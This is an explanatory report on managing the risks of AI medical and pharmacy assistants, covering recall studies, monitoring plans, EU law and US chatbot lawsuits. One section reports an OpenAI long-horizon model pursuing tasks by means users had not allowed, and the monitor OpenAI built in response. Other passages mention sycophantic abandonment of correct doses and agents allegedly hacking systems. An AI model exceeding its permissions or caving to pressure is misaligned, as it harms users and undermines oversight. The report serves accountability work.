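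*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The link became much weaker after adjustment for other characteristics. Devices with no public information on whether a study existed had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the risk of software alone.

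The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they don't confirm each other independently. A recall also depends on somebody finding the fault. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies had much higher odds of a recall, which might reflect pressure to launch quickly or more customers to notice problems. A company that monitors its devices well may recall more of them than a careless one. The evidence is consistent with clinical testing preventing recalls, but it can't establish how many it prevents.

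It also doesn't show how many recalls came from known weaknesses of AI. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found that companies attributed 42% of 162 recalls to software design, a category that can include ordinary programming errors. Another 23% were still under investigation. A more useful clue is that, in Ren and colleagues' data, the most common type of reported problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them, affecting 12 of the 43. Tests of the software alone can easily miss such problems.

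### Turning failures into new tests

In 2026, OpenAI found an unfamiliar weakness while a limited group inside the company was using a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes kept pursuing a task by means its users had not allowed. The existing release tests had not revealed this. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

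OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, gave users a better view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

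The small group of users and the ability to pause access kept the problem manageable. But OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them, and it graded the results itself. A team that follows this example should also write new test cases, as it should after any fix.

### What to settle before launch

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing the indicators beforehand, including how often staff override the system, and lists responses that range from a review to withdrawal. The pharmacy chain might agree on this plan:

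| Signal | Alarm level | Who responds | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked sample | 8 errors in 300 answers | Chief pharmacist, the same day | Replace answers about the affected medicines with the official dose table |
| Mix of medicines | PSI above 0.2 on at least 1,000 questions | Product team, within two days | Grade 100 extra answers about the medicines that customers now ask about more |
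| Declined questions | Twice the usual share in a day | Engineer on duty, within an hour | Check for changes to the model or the dose table |
| Report of an injury or a missed emergency | One | Chief pharmacist, at once | Switch off the assistant for that kind of question |

The levels are starting points, and the chain should adjust them after a few months, using the false and missed alarms recorded by then. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence on monitoring in live use, and most of it comes from rich countries and technically advanced fields such as radiology. Each alarm needs a named person responsible for it, because monitoring can easily become nobody's job, a problem that *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* examines through interviews. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and permission to act without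 a meeting.

The chain should rehearse switching back to the earlier version and time how long it takes. It may find that the supplier no longer offers that version, or that the version now gives outdated doses. A simpler fallback is to turn off the chat and show the official dose table with the pharmacists' phone number. Customers who need advice can reach the pharmacists only during opening hours, so the page also needs the emergency number.

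After the immediate response, the team adds the failure to its list of known weaknesses. Suppose pharmacists discover that the assistant forgets a customer's kidney disease after about 15 messages. The entry records that trigger, how often the failure occurred and the version involved. Testers then write new conversations of 5, 15 and 30 messages involving different illnesses, and the chief pharmacist adds a threshold to the release rule. The chain also reports the failure to the AI company. The next version must pass the new test before any customer can use it.

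## What the law expects developers to foresee

A company that keeps lists of weaknesses, test results and incident reports creates a record of what it knew and when. That record matters in court because a company's legal duties often depend on what it could have foreseen. European Union law will require developers of some systems to look for foreseeable risks before release. In the United States, courts mostly decide after an injury whether the company should have foreseen it.

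### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit. Others are part of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Advice about medicines is not on the list, but the pharmacy assistant could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device. The last column assumes that it does.

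| Article | What the developer must do | What the pharmacy chain would need |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test against thresholds chosen beforehand | List of weaknesses, setting statement, release rule |
| 13: information for deployers | State the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to harm | Instructions for the smaller pharmacy that buys the assistant |
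| 15: accuracy and robustness | Keep performance at an appropriate level throughout the system's life, and protect it against errors and attacks | Tests with misspellings, objections and planted text |
| 72: monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance in use, following a written plan | Weekly sample of graded answers |

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A parent halving an adult dose for a child fits this definition. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it may also cover predictable malicious misuse. The intended purpose includes any use the developer advertises. If the chain advertised the assistant "for the whole family", it could hardly argue that children's doses were outside its purpose.

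Article 9 requires developers to estimate the risks of misuse, but its clause on countermeasures covers only risks identified under intended use. A developer could argue that it has to measure the danger from misuse but not reduce it. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because Article 13 still requires a warning and EU product liability law takes foreseeable misuse into account.

#### Which duties apply now

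The four articles were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies access to the technical standards before the duties began.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
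| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the date of the new ban. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes their design significantly.

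Article 53 already requires most suppliers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A deployer in the EU, such as a pharmacy chain, can cite this article when it asks its supplier about known weaknesses.

Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to *risk modelling*: they work out the pathways by which a model could cause such harm, starting from written scenarios and using methods at least as good as the state of the art. This resembles tracing the routes from a weakness to an injury, but on a larger scale. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

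- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but wrong doses at one pharmacy chain are unlikely to count as one, and the chain still has to do its own analysis.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

A different law, the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim.

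A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive's preamble gives the predictable behaviour of children as an example. It also says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the pharmacy chain could not escape liability by listing every mistake its assistant might make.

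#### The defence that nobody could have known

A company can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the company put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at that time, whether or not the company's staff had it.

In a 1997 case about the previous directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice illustrated what "accessible" means. A manufacturer could be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal, but perhaps not of one that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Translation software has narrowed this exception, and most research on the weaknesses of language models is free online in English.

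Suppose the pharmacy assistant goes on the market in January 2027. In March it abandons a correct dose when a customer objects, and the customer is injured. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published their study of sycophancy in 2023. No court has yet applied the new directive, so the right-hand column gives likely results:

| The chain's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Nobody on our team had read the paper" | Fails, because the test is what was accessible |
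| "The paper tested other models" | Weak, because the chain could have run the same kind of test on its own |
| "The paper appeared after we launched" | Not true here. In another case it could help a company that no longer controls its product, but it would help much less with a chatbot that the company still runs and updates |
| "Nobody knows how to remove this weakness" | Doesn't help, because the defence is about discovering a defect, not curing it |
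| "Papers described the weakness, but not the condition that triggered it here" | The best argument. The court must decide how specific the knowledge had to be |

Even if the defence fails, the customer still has to prove that the assistant was defective. A published weakness doesn't prove this, because people may not have a right to expect a chatbot that never makes mistakes. They have a stronger claim to expect the right dose from a pharmacy that could have shown the official table beside every answer. Some countries may not allow the defence, because the directive lets member states exclude it in certain circumstances.

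### The American chatbot cases

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by an advocacy group, points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. People who believe a chatbot has harmed them therefore rely on older legal claims, whose details vary by state:

- **Negligence:** the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and this caused an injury.
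- **Design defect:** the design made the product unreasonably dangerous, judged by what ordinary consumers expect or by whether a safer design was feasible.
- **Failure to warn:** the company did not adequately warn of a danger that it knew about or should have known about.

#### What plaintiffs say was known

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes all three of these claims, among others, and names Sam Altman as a defendant. Its allegations concern suicides, mass shootings and harm to children.

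Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew of the danger. In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general weakness, but weaker evidence about later models. OpenAI also gave the problem as a reason for further safety training, which the report describes.

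Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If proven, this would matter more than the quotation because it concerns a decision about a particular model. The complaint relies largely on press reports and former employees, whose accounts no court has tested yet.

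When a company learned of a weakness also matters. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but that statement doesn't show whether the company knew this in April 2025, when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents later sued OpenAI, died by suicide.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws. They allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT. Kampmark's opinion column *Defective products* (2026) lists some of the marketing at issue, including the app's "13+" rating and a claim that it was safe by default.

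This kind of claim may be easier to prove than one over a single death, because a state can try to show that OpenAI's advertising contradicted what the company knew without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. However, Fortune notes that the allegations may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

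#### What the companies answer

The companies dispute causation, foreseeability and whether these laws apply to chatbots at all.

In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it. The repeated directions to seek help could also support his parents' case, because they suggest that ChatGPT had repeatedly detected the danger. Developers won't be able to cite earlier signs of risk in every case. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the suicide of a 15-year-old who, his family's lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems.

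Several suits concern a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a man who had used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It may have had no way to predict this attack, but it could expect that some of its hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with violence. Whether OpenAI is liable depends partly on which kind of foresight the law requires, and courts will have to decide that, much as they will with the European defence.

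OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Google has argued that a chatbot's constantly changing answers don't suit product liability law, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If courts agree that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots, plaintiffs will lose their design defect claims but may still be able to sue for negligence.

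OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

#### What courts have decided

The most informative ruling so far came in May 2025, in a case against Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the companies argued the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed over the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

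Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let several claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so her ruling isn't a finding that the app was defective or caused the death. Character.AI later settled, which doesn't establish liability either.

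Other rulings have dealt with where and when cases will proceed:

- The February 2026 order that combined mental-health cases in California covered twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).
- In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI had pointed to related cases in state court.
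- In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports.

None of these rulings decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm. Later in September, Florida sought to halt OpenAI's development, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

### Whether to write weaknesses down

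OpenAI published a frank sentence about its model in the GPT-4 report, and three years later Florida used it to argue that the company had knowingly endangered the public. A company might therefore prefer not to write about its model's weaknesses, since a state could not quote such a sentence from a competitor that never tested for the problem. Internal records can do more damage than published statements. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will concentrate on missing warnings and on risk data that companies concealed.

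Test records are most damaging in court when a company knew the results and did little about them. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981, Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. Ford sold the car without available fixes, and the tests helped to justify punitive damages.

Keeping no records is also risky. Plaintiffs only have to prove that a company *should* have known of a danger, and they can use published research to do it. If the pharmacy chain had never tested for sycophancy, plaintiffs could show the jury the 2023 study and ask why not. Employees can also testify about what they knew. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others, concerned about OpenAI's agents hacking other systems, asked the company to preserve relevant documents and not to punish whistleblowers. A company that destroys records once it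 expects a lawsuit can face court penalties.

In U.S. federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. This rule doesn't cover records from before the injury showing that the company knew of the problem.

European law will make it harder for developers to withhold information about their systems. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume the product defective if the company doesn't comply. That rule works well against a company that hides a test result, but it is less clear how it would apply to one that never ran the test.

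The pharmacy chain could leave either of these records:

> Assistant abandoned 36 of 400 correct doses. Launch approved.

> The assistant abandoned 36 of 400 correct doses, and the launch was stopped. The official dose now appears beside every answer, and there were no failures in 600 new conversations. The chief pharmacist approved the launch.

A record showing that a company found a risk and ignored it would probably hurt the company more in court than having no record, but a record showing that it acted on the risk would help. A company that intends to act on its findings therefore has good reason to write them down. One that expects to ignore them may still gain by not looking for risks, especially in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring companies to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results, which would remove much of that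 advantage.

### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer may work for a regulator, an insurer, a court or a customer. These documents show whether a company looked for known weaknesses and acted on them:

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Setting statement | Does it include foreseeable misuse? Does the company's advertising promise uses that the statement rules out? |
| List of known weaknesses | Which published weaknesses of similar systems are missing? When did someone last update it? |
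| Stress tests | Do the records include failed tests, the model's version and the number of independent trials? |
| Hazard analysis | Does every serious route to harm have a countermeasure and a person responsible for it? |
| Release rule and decision | Did the company set the thresholds before it saw the results? Who approved the release, and what happened to testers' doubts? |
| Supplier's documents | Which weaknesses did the supplier disclose, and did the company test for them in its own product? |
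| Instructions and warnings | Do they give the failure rates from the tests, and tell deployers what to do? |
| Monitoring plan and alarm log | How quickly did someone respond to each alarm, and what did they change? |
| Complaints and incident reports | Did the company add new failures to its list and its tests? |

The reviewer should ask for original files with their edit histories, because a company can write a convincing risk assessment after an accident. Interviews with testers can reveal doubts that nobody recorded.

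A reviewer can find a missing step in a long set of documents by choosing a weakness that researchers had published at least a year before launch and following it through every document. In the pharmacy, the reviewer might start with the 2023 study of sycophancy, find its entry in the chain's list, and then look for the test, the threshold, the decision and the monitoring. If a later document leaves the weakness out, the reviewer should ask who decided to drop it and why.
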